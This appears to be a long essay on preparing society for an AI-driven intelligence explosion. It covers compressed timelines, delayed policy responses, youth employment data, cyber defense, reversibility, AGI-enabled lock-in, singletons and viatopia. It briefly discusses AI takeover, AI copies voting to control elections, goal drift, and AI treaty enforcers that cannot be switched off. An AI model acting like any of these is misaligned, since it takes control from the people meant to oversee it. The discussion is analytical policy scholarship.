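Waiting periods and ceilings on capability would give society more time, but people would still have to use it well. Even if every AI system did exactly what its developers and users intended, AI could still help a country build weapons that frighten its neighbors into attacking first, or take over the work of a million clerks before anyone had found them other jobs. Society's stability would then depend on how quickly its institutions and economy could recover from such shocks.

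### A century in ten years

In the Forethought paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925. In their scenario, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. Astronauts land on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a very different and much riskier decision.

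If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. But people would still think and learn at their usual speed, and many institutions would keep their schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They think a speed-up of this size is more likely than not if AI development continues without an agreement to slow it. They estimated in 2025 that human research effort was growing by about 4% a year, while the amount of research AI could do was growing about 25-fold a year. In their model, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. Even in their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or roughly ten-million-fold over the decade.

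That leaves a large margin for error, but more thinking doesn't make a drug trial or a particle accelerator run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average, so fields such as mathematics and computing could make up for slow ones. This is a fair defense of the figure, but it also makes the figure a poorer guide to how much society would have to cope with, since a century of progress in mathematics would disrupt most people's lives far less than the same amount of progress in weapons.

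They call the most important decisions of such a period grand challenges. The best known is an AI takeover, but many others would remain even if AI were obedient. Laboratories might engineer deadlier diseases. Factories could build armed drones the size of insects, and one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. If a country came close to an effective missile defense, a rival that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack first. Dictators now need soldiers and officials willing to carry out their orders, and automated armies and bureaucracies would remove that check.

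Other challenges concern rules that hardly exist yet. Governments would have to decide who may claim resources in space and whether the law should protect the interests of AI systems, if they have any. If each copy of an AI could vote, the system that copied itself fastest would control elections. People might believe AI-written propaganda, or become so wary of persuasion that they ignore good arguments. MacAskill and Moorhouse also list sharing the new wealth as a challenge, and warn that most of the coming technologies might be ones nobody has imagined.

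### Why not leave it to a later AI?

An aligned superintelligence would presumably be better than people at solving these problems, which is a reason to work only on alignment and leave the rest until later. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning in some cases, such as advanced nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late enough for AI to do most of the preparation.

Some problems will arise before the AI that could solve them exists. If a group uses moderately capable AI to seize a government, a later and wiser system may not be able to restore the old balance of power, because the group will control that system too.

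Some opportunities for agreement also expire. While neither the United States nor China knows which will reach superintelligence first, each could gain by promising to share the benefits, because most countries would value a guaranteed fifth of an enormous fortune more than a one-in-five chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. Treaties and new institutions can also take years to set up, and superintelligence may not speed up negotiations much.

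Finally, good advice helps leaders only if they can get it and are willing to take it. In 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best AI models, although the public could.

The argument is convincing about timing, but it doesn't show what governments should prepare for. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that even a careful forecaster in 1925 would have missed many of the century's main developments. They therefore strongly emphasize improving decisions in general, which would help even with problems nobody predicted.

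### When a correction arrives late

If a century's worth of change happens in ten years, society will go through thirty years' worth of change in the three years it takes to pass a law. That would be like governing today's internet with rules that legislators began drafting in the mid-1990s.

A simple equation shows what delay can do:

x′(t) = −k·x(t − d)

Here x is the size of a problem, x′ is how fast it is changing, k is the strength of the response and d is the delay before the response takes effect. For example, suppose a region is short of 100 electricians. Each year it starts training a number equal to k times the current shortage, and training takes three years. If it ends up with too many electricians, it retrains some of them for other work, which also takes three years. This table gives the shortage over time, with a minus sign for a surplus:

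| Years since the first trainees qualified | k = 0.1 | k = 1/3 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 | 0 | −200 |
| 6 | 45 | −50 | −50 |
| 9 | 28 | −17 | 550 |
| 12 | 17 | 21 | −313 |
| 15 | 10 | 16 | −1,153 |

With k at 0.1, the shortage fades. With k at 1/3, the region overshoots but eventually settles. With k at 1, it enrolls 100 people a year for three years before the first group qualifies, so it trains 300 electricians to fill 100 jobs. It then overreacts to the surplus, and each swing tends to be bigger than the last.

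Swings in the shortage shrink if k·d is below π/2, or about 1.57, and grow if it is above. At exactly π/2, the shortage follows a sine wave of constant size, x = sin(ωt). Its rate of change is ω cos(ωt), and the delayed response is −k sin(ωt − ωd). These are equal at all times if ω = k and ωd = π/2, so k·d = π/2.

Now suppose new construction requires 10 more electricians every year. With k at 0.1, the shortage levels off at 100, because the region then trains 10 a year. If construction speeds up tenfold, the same policy leaves a shortage of 1,000. To hold it at 100, the region would have to raise k to 1, but with a three-year delay k·d would be 3, and the shortage would never settle. The stronger policy can work only if training takes less than about a year and a half.

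This is an illustration, not evidence about societies. Real governments can forecast a shortage and act before it appears, and they have many ways to respond, with different delays. But it shows why a government can't always make up for a late response with a stronger one. One remedy is a pace limit, which would slow the problem itself. The other is to shorten the time it takes to notice a problem, decide what to do and act.

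### Noticing the change in time

Employment is a useful test of how quickly people notice. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, using records from the American payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

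Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

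Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where people use it more as an aid.

These findings are disputed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google economists had blamed interest rates, while other critics pointed to earlier overhiring by technology companies or to remote work. Iscenko and Millet (2026) denied that an earlier version of the study was a sign that AI was already destroying jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and control for remote work. But they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it opened before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller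 effect.

France has a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people under 30.

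CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports on a Statistics Canada study suggesting that young people may find it harder to get a job, but that AI isn't necessarily to blame.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a US government survey to look for a jump in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026. They found none, whether they compared the graduates with earlier years, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking as unemployed raised the graduates' rate by almost two percentage points, but the rate still didn't increase significantly in 2026. These findings could be consistent with the payroll data if young people who couldn't find office jobs took other work.

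So far, AI may have closed some of the usual routes into a career, but it hasn't put a large part of the workforce out of a job. An economy can absorb a shock this limited. But firms that hire few beginners today may run short of experienced staff in ten years, unless AI can replace those people too.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not document even this modest change until August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If change were ten times faster, those 33 months would contain more than 27 years of change at the current pace. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they argue for continuous measurement, and they now update their main results every month.

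### Deciding before the emergency

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if AI advances in many modest steps, people may never agree that anything unusual is happening. They suggest choosing in advance a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. At Anthropic, AI's share of the research had already reached 26% by August 2026, so anyone who wants such a trigger should choose it soon.

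A trigger can also speed up the response. A legislature could spend three years debating a wage subsidy for young workers, then write the law so that payments start automatically when hiring falls below a set level. Because the debate would happen before the emergency, it wouldn't delay the payments.

The hard part is choosing what to measure. If a law had used the payroll data and a 15% threshold, payments would have started by July 2025. If it had used a jump in graduate unemployment, they would still not have started by the summer of 2026. The first law might have led to public spending on a problem that AI didn't cause, and the second might have left a real one unaddressed. A sensible law would probably use several measures and start with a small payment that legislators could raise or cancel.

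Governments could also make decisions faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse want public servants to have secure access to the best AI models and to start training with them now, so that they aren't learning to use them during a crisis. This would speed up research and drafting, but it wouldn't do much for steps that are slow on purpose, such as hearing objections from the people a law would affect.

### Income when labor is no longer scarce

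Most households live on wages, and employers pay good wages partly because skilled people are hard to find. If a company can copy an AI worker for the price of computing power, it has little reason to pay a person much more than that for the same work. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if labor's share of income shrinks a lot and governments don't redistribute, most income will go to owners of capital and land, a much smaller group than wage earners.

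For example, suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income. AI then doubles the size of the economy, but the wage share falls to 20%. Total wages would fall by a third. A 12.5% tax on the owners' income after the change would make up the loss. The country could easily afford this, but it would need to pass the tax while wage earners still had enough political influence. A government that relied on taxing wages would also lose revenue just as more people needed help.

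Nothing on this scale has happened yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found changes mainly in employment rather than base pay, and only for a narrow group of workers. That makes this a good time to design the payments and taxes, because nobody yet knows exactly who will pay and who will receive.

### Defenses that keep up with attacks

Attackers can adopt new technology quickly because they don't have to worry much about breaking the systems they attack. They may also need less money than defenders. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that it was much cheaper to build and operate a swarm of drones than to protect against one.

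In computing, defenders may run short of time as well as money, because AI models such as OpenAI's Astra can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Suppose attackers used to need 60 days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack, and a hospital takes 30 days to install the repair, so it was safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 28 days with each new flaw, even though it installs repairs as quickly as before. It could close this gap by using AI to test and install repairs within a day, if it had the staff and money to change its routine.

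Essential services are a particular concern. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is entering the core operations of American critical infrastructure faster than people are learning to guard against the risks. For example, a power company that uses AI to run its grid gives attackers another way to break in.

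Building biological defenses would take longer than repairing software. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiles of protective equipment, ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air, and systems to detect new diseases. These would also help against natural epidemics, so a government wouldn't have wasted the money if no biological weapon ever appeared.

### Keeping mistakes reversible

A society that has to decide quickly will make more mistakes, so it needs to be able to undo them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest making some early rules temporary. For instance, countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems until they have had time to think about who should own those systems. If the agreement turned out to be a mistake, they could drop it and launch a few years late, but if they let the first company launch and later regretted it, they might never catch up with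 the probes.

They also warn about inventions that would make promises too hard to undo. Two countries might put AI systems in charge of enforcing a treaty, and the systems could keep enforcing it after both countries wanted to end it. Such a treaty would be more credible than an ordinary one, which helps when neither side trusts the other. An expiry date would keep most of that benefit while giving the next generation a say.

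A decision can also become hard to reverse because nobody remembers the old way of doing things. If a water company lets AI run its pumps for ten years, the engineers who knew how to run them by hand will have left. The company could preserve this skill by having staff run the pumps one day a month. That costs money and seems pointless while nothing goes wrong, so a company under pressure from cheaper rivals will probably stop unless a regulator requires it.

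### Do institutions set the pace?

The computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think society will have more time than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they argue that AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI does, although they consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, comparing AI with electricity and the internet.

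Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may soon find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They ask how to make the trials faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing in computer simulations, whereas some people conclude that AI won't change medicine much and others assume that superintelligence will somehow get around the trials. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions help keep society stable during the change, but need serious reform to keep doing so.

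MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slow experiments to hold AI back less. They argue that if experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most useful ones and analyzing the results. AI could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. To allow for the remaining delays, they assume that making a century of progress in a decade would take ten times the research effort their simple model implies, and they still think AI could supply it.

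Slow trials give society more time before new drugs arrive, but faster discovery would put pressure on the people who run them. If a laboratory has a hundred promising drugs and can properly test only ten, its managers will look for ways to test less thoroughly. Much of society's protection against dangerous products depends on this testing.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet automate research as a whole. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. A result like this can go out of date within months, but they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

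Since they expect capable AI to be widely available whatever the leading companies do, they want a broad set of defenses, with alignment as only one part. They call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected part. That may be less true of funding now. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, and that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. But a funding commitment does not guarantee repaired water systems or trained hospital security teams, and one foundation's priorities can change.

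Cyberattacks may be an exception to the idea that institutions set the pace of change. A hospital needs budgets, approvals and training before it can change how it works, whereas a criminal with an open model needs none of these. Institutions may therefore slow the useful effects of AI more than the harmful ones, which would make society less stable. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that this is why they want more resilience, but it still makes the bottlenecks less reassuring.

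Several developments would count more directly against the view of Kapoor and colleagues. One would be a large fall in total employment in exposed occupations within a year or two, since that would mean firms had reorganized much faster than they did for earlier technologies. Another would be AI agents producing open-ended research that experts accept, followed by a rapid increase in finished products as well as in ideas. The clearest would be companies and governments letting AI make the decisions that used to cause delays, such as whether to approve a loan, a building or a drug. People and their organizations would then no longer be the bottleneck that the argument relies on.

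## Could the world afterwards be stable, and would that be good?

Every political order so far has eventually fallen or changed beyond recognition, but Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove most of the causes of such change. They think people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

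By their definition, a feature of the future becomes locked in when people previously could not predict how it would turn out, but now only a few outcomes are likely. A feature can be locked in even if somebody still has the power to change it. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that rulers may be able to change their minds but never do so.

### How an institution could last a million years

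An institution's members first have to remember what it is for. Writing helped with this, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by new technology. An AI that had spent years learning the views of the institution's founders could answer such questions, and computers could copy its memory file exactly.

Suppose the file is a trillion bits long and the institution keeps 25 copies. Once a year it resets every bit to the value that most copies show. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others, the chance of any lasting error in a million years is about 5%. With 31 copies, the chance over a billion years is about 0.3%. Finnveden has noted that storing 25 copies of every bit a civilization handles would be a heavy burden, but doing so for a few crucial files would be easy. A fire or a war can destroy many bits at once,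 so the institution would also keep the copies far apart.

The institution then needs AI that faithfully acts on the stored goal. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that this is easier than the usual alignment problem, because human-level AI would be enough and an institution without rivals could use slow, expensive methods. But AI systems have to keep learning about the world, and learning might change their goals. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give each the evidence in a different order and compare their conclusions. Systems that had learned less, and so had fewer chances to drift, could supervise those that had been working for a long time. If some argument reliably changed the systems' goals, the institution could keep them from encountering it. A very cautious institution might stop all philosophical or technological progress.

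Finally, the institution must be able to survive attacks and natural disasters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that it already has uncontested military and economic power, so they focus on disasters. They cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the chance that a natural disaster causes human extinction or permanent collapse this century. At that rate, the chance over a million years would be about 63%, so an AI civilization would have to be much more resilient than ours. They expect that it would be, because large asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and computers can run on nuclear power.

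To prevent rebellion, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting roughly enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output. The plan therefore depends on much cheaper computing, which the three expect. They also think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

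They are arguing about what is feasible, not what is likely. They consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid, but are less sure about faithful AI because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by allowing no progress at all. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think a trillion-year order is more likely than not to be possible. Their case is much more careful than Holden Karnofsky's earlier one, which he called "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in most important century lock in* on Cold Takes. Still, nobody has yet kept a digital file, let alone an aligned AGI, for even a century.

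### What used to bring governments down

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four overlapping reasons why past governments didn't last.

| Cause | Past example | How the cause might disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Aging and death | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and China | Medicine might end aging, and AI systems need not die |
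| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Inventions might run out, or rulers might become too strong for them to matter |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launched coups or let them happen | Loyal AI could replace soldiers and officials |

Removing one cause of dictators losing power may make little difference. The report mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that, without aging, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, so most dictators must lose power for other reasons. Loyal AI soldiers would probably do more to keep a dictator in power than an end to aging would.

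Foreign intervention would stop only if there were no foreign powers, or if none of them could win a war. These correspond to the two main forms a lasting world order could take.

### A single highest authority

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a machine such as Goertzel's AI nanny, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Its inhabitants could still disagree about most things, as citizens of a democracy do.

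A singleton is good at handling disturbances that come from rivalry, because it has authority over all the rivals. It could make two AI developers wait when they would otherwise race, and it could prevent an arms race or a scramble for resources in space in the same way.

A singleton's own mistakes are more dangerous. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system, people leave, rivals overtake it, and its citizens can see others living better. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they saw this contrast. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, so, as Bostrom puts it, "All the eggs are in one basket." He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. That would help, but the central authority could end any of these social experiments if its success were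 embarrassing.

Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because human groups have grown from bands to nation states and international bodies. This trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because large political units also split. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires broke up.

### Several powers in balance

In a balance of powers, several states or alliances are each too strong for any of the others to conquer profitably. This order can survive the failure of one member, because the others carry on and offer a better example. It can also survive an invention that everyone gets at about the same time. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) suggests that relative advantages may shrink when many agents gain similar enhancements.

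AI is harder to absorb because a lead may help the leader pull further ahead, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes. In the growth equation dA/dt = cA^p, whether this happens depends on p. Suppose two powers develop AI separately, with c equal to 1, and start at capabilities of 1 and 0.9, so the leader is 11% ahead. At time 1.98, the leader is only 5% ahead if p is 0.5 and still 11% ahead if p is 1. If p is 1.5, the leader is 41 times as capable, and the balance has broken without aggression from either side. Real rivals copy and steal from each other, which would narrow the gap.

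The same paper proposes that safeguards in AI hardware could support a promise between states that their AI projects won't significantly change the balance of power, or a narrower promise that the projects won't undermine anyone's nuclear deterrent. The narrower promise is probably easier to make, because it would allow one country to become much richer as long as the others could still defend themselves.

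A balance of powers could survive even a large lead if defending territory took far fewer resources than attacking it. In the past, new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches, but Forethought's essay on path-dependence suggests that defenders of distant star systems might keep their advantage forever. Whoever claimed the most territory at the start could then keep it, so a balance of powers can also produce lock-in.

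AI might also make deterrence more rigid. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that a country could irrevocably commit to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if doing so also hurt the country. This might discourage attackers, but nobody could call off the response after a false alarm.

None of this protects people from AI that they don't control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that agreements usually hold when both sides need each other. A predator would starve without its prey, but an invasive species can wipe out a competitor and take its place. AI may be more like the invasive species, since developers design it to do human work. A stable balance between human governments therefore still requires alignment, or at least AI that people can keep under control.

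### Can any order hold together?

Wolf Tivy argues in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* that no agent or system of values can stay coherent indefinitely. A successful system changes the world and so undermines its own assumptions. Liberty, for example, had a clearer meaning in 18th-century America than it does now. A large order also has to divide its work among armies, cities, industries and other bodies whose practical interests conflict, and without an outside enemy they have little reason to stay united. Tivy adds that theorems such as Gödel's and Löb's suggest that no reasoning system can fully model its own consequences. He concludes that a stable singleton and long-term alignment are both impossible.

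The safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in* partly address this. Two AI-run agencies that share a goal, and that supervisors regularly reset, have less to fight about than two human ministries whose officials want promotion. Even human ministries can quarrel over budgets for decades without starting a civil war. The theorems rule out certain kinds of proof, but an institution doesn't need a proof if the risk is low enough.

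How low the risk of breakup must be depends on what "indefinitely" means. An order with a 1% chance of breaking up each century would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years but almost no chance of lasting a million. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be about 1 in 100,000 per century. Nobody has shown that a risk this low is achievable, though Tivy doesn't show that it's impossible.

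His point about changing meanings is harder to answer. Suppose the founders tell an AI to preserve democracy, and people later learn to copy their minds. The AI has to decide whether each copy gets a vote, and fresh copies of the original AI might disagree about what the founders would have wanted. The institution could avoid the question by banning the technology, but repeated bans like this would lead to stagnation. Tivy may well be right that a society can't keep changing the world and also keep all its values fixed.

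Even so, an unstable future could still be dangerous. Tivy himself expects AGI to cause human extinction if it works, and recommends slowing development to give people more time to adapt. He would settle for "stability and relative continuity" instead of permanent control.

### When the stable order is a bad one

In *The Age of Superintelligence*, Ishizaki and Sugiyama assume that superintelligence arrives safely and stays under its creators' control. They still predict a lasting division between those who own it and everyone else.

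They call AI superintelligent if, for every cognitive test, some model scores at least as well as people do, or some AI could build such a model in a finite time. They argue that employers will therefore replace people in virtually every task, provided that AI costs no more. That condition matters because a model could match a lawyer's test scores and still be more expensive than the lawyer. If AI becomes cheap enough, the conclusion is plausible for work where only the result counts, but weaker where people care who does the work. Ishizaki and Sugiyama observe that a car can easily beat the sprinter Usain Bolt over 100 meters, but nobody values the car more for it.

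The next step is that power goes to the owners. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how wealth from AI could bring political power, and how other people's interests would then count for less and less in major decisions. But ownership can take many forms. Pension funds hold shares in AI companies for millions of people, and governments could build their own data centers. Anyone can also download open-weight models, though these offer limited protection if a few organizations control most of the chips needed to run them.

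Ishizaki and Sugiyama then claim that the owners would never let anyone else gain comparable power. The owners would cap everyone else's technology, censor information and let people compete only over things that didn't threaten them. Ishizaki and Sugiyama call this "broken communism". This is the weakest part of their argument, because they treat the owners as one group with one interest. Rival owners might offer the public a share of power in return for support. Ishizaki and Sugiyama accept that a society where everyone benefits is possible, but doubt that people who had raced to an intelligence explosion would choose it. Their worry about what sort of person would win such a race is justified.

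Ishizaki and Sugiyama also say little about why the division would last. Loyal AI soldiers and officials, as described in *AGI and Lock-in*, could maintain it. The full prediction therefore depends on cheap AI, concentrated computing power, united owners and loyal machines. If each had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 24%. That is far below the near-certainty with which they write, but it would still be alarming.

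Such an order might not look oppressive. Forethought's essay suggests that rulers could design AI citizens, and perhaps eventually human children, to approve of their rule. The rulers would then not need to spy on anyone, and an outside observer would see a calm and contented country.

A society can also settle into a bad state without a tyrant. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that people's responses to even a perfectly aligned AI can tip society into a worse equilibrium, a state that nobody can improve by acting alone. For example, if AI assistants write excellent applications for every job seeker, employers may stop reading applications and hire only people they know. Each assistant has done what its user wanted, but newcomers without connections are worse off. An employer who went back to reading applications would face thousands that all looked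 equally good.

Even well-meant values can become harmful if nobody can revise them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that by 2050, systems built on the values of 2026 could be working against what people want. If someone had permanently fixed the world's values in 1800, slavery might still be legal in many countries.

### Staying able to change course

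A social order stable enough to recover from every coup may also undo every attempt to improve it, because reforms disturb a society just as coups do. *What is lock in* cites the physicist David Deutsch's distinction between static societies, which hold their values in place, and dynamic ones, which keep revising them. A static society may be very good at surviving other threats but still fail because of its own errors.

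*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a compromise in which an institution resists all change except through a few approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This mainly fixes the procedure for making decisions. Some permanence may even be necessary to keep the future open, because without it a later group could lock in its own values.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives a reason to care about how good the future is, not only whether humanity survives. His illustrative numbers, which are close to his own views, are an 80% chance that humanity survives this century and a future 10% as good as the best achievable if it does. Making survival certain would then add 2% of the best future's value (0.2 × 0.1). Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9), which is 36 times as much. The comparison depends heavily on the 10% figure, which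 nobody can measure, and MacAskill acknowledges that improving the long-term future may be harder than preventing a catastrophe.

He thinks committing to one vision of an ideal society now would be "a great mistake", because we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He would instead aim for what he calls viatopia, a condition from which society can guide itself toward a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. In a viatopia, the risk of existential catastrophe would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions carefully while many options were still open.

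One way to keep options open is to give new laws and institutions an expiry date, perhaps after 20 years, as MacAskill proposes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, started with interim agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

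If AI made change ten times faster, a law that expires after 20 years would go unreviewed through two centuries' worth of change. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years.

Expiry dates also have a drawback. If legislators review laws every 20 years and wrongly renew a bad one 70% of the time, it has only a 17% chance of surviving five reviews, or a century. But if they wrongly drop a good law 5% of the time, it has a 23% chance of being lost within that century. A society could probably tolerate that risk for a law about mining asteroids, but a ban on weapons that could destroy civilization needs stronger protection because a single lapse might be fatal.

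MacAskill would also delay large claims to resources in space. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow everyone else without fighting a war. An agreement might be easier to sign now if it took effect only when the space economy reached, say, 1% of the size of Earth's. He warns that many of his proposals may turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

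Short-term power can also grow into permanent power, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40. If it had a 90% chance of completing each stage, it would have a 35% chance of completing ten, which would take more than 10,000 years.

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* expresses the hope that periods of reflection could grow in the same way. The leading country might pause frontier AI development for a month and use that time to decide whether it needed longer. Or it might invite every country to a one-month convention on how to govern the world after AGI. If the delegates couldn't agree on a final constitution, they could adopt one that lasted a year and keep negotiating.

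At first it could be hard to tell a government that wanted more time to think from one that wanted more time in power, because either could keep asking for extensions. An expiry date protects people only if those who oppose an extension are still strong enough to refuse it. A government with an army of loyal machines can ignore the date. MacAskill's proposals for preventing autocracy therefore matter more than the expiry clause. He wants several companies to supply military AI, several branches of government to oversee it, and developers to build systems that refuse to take part in a coup.
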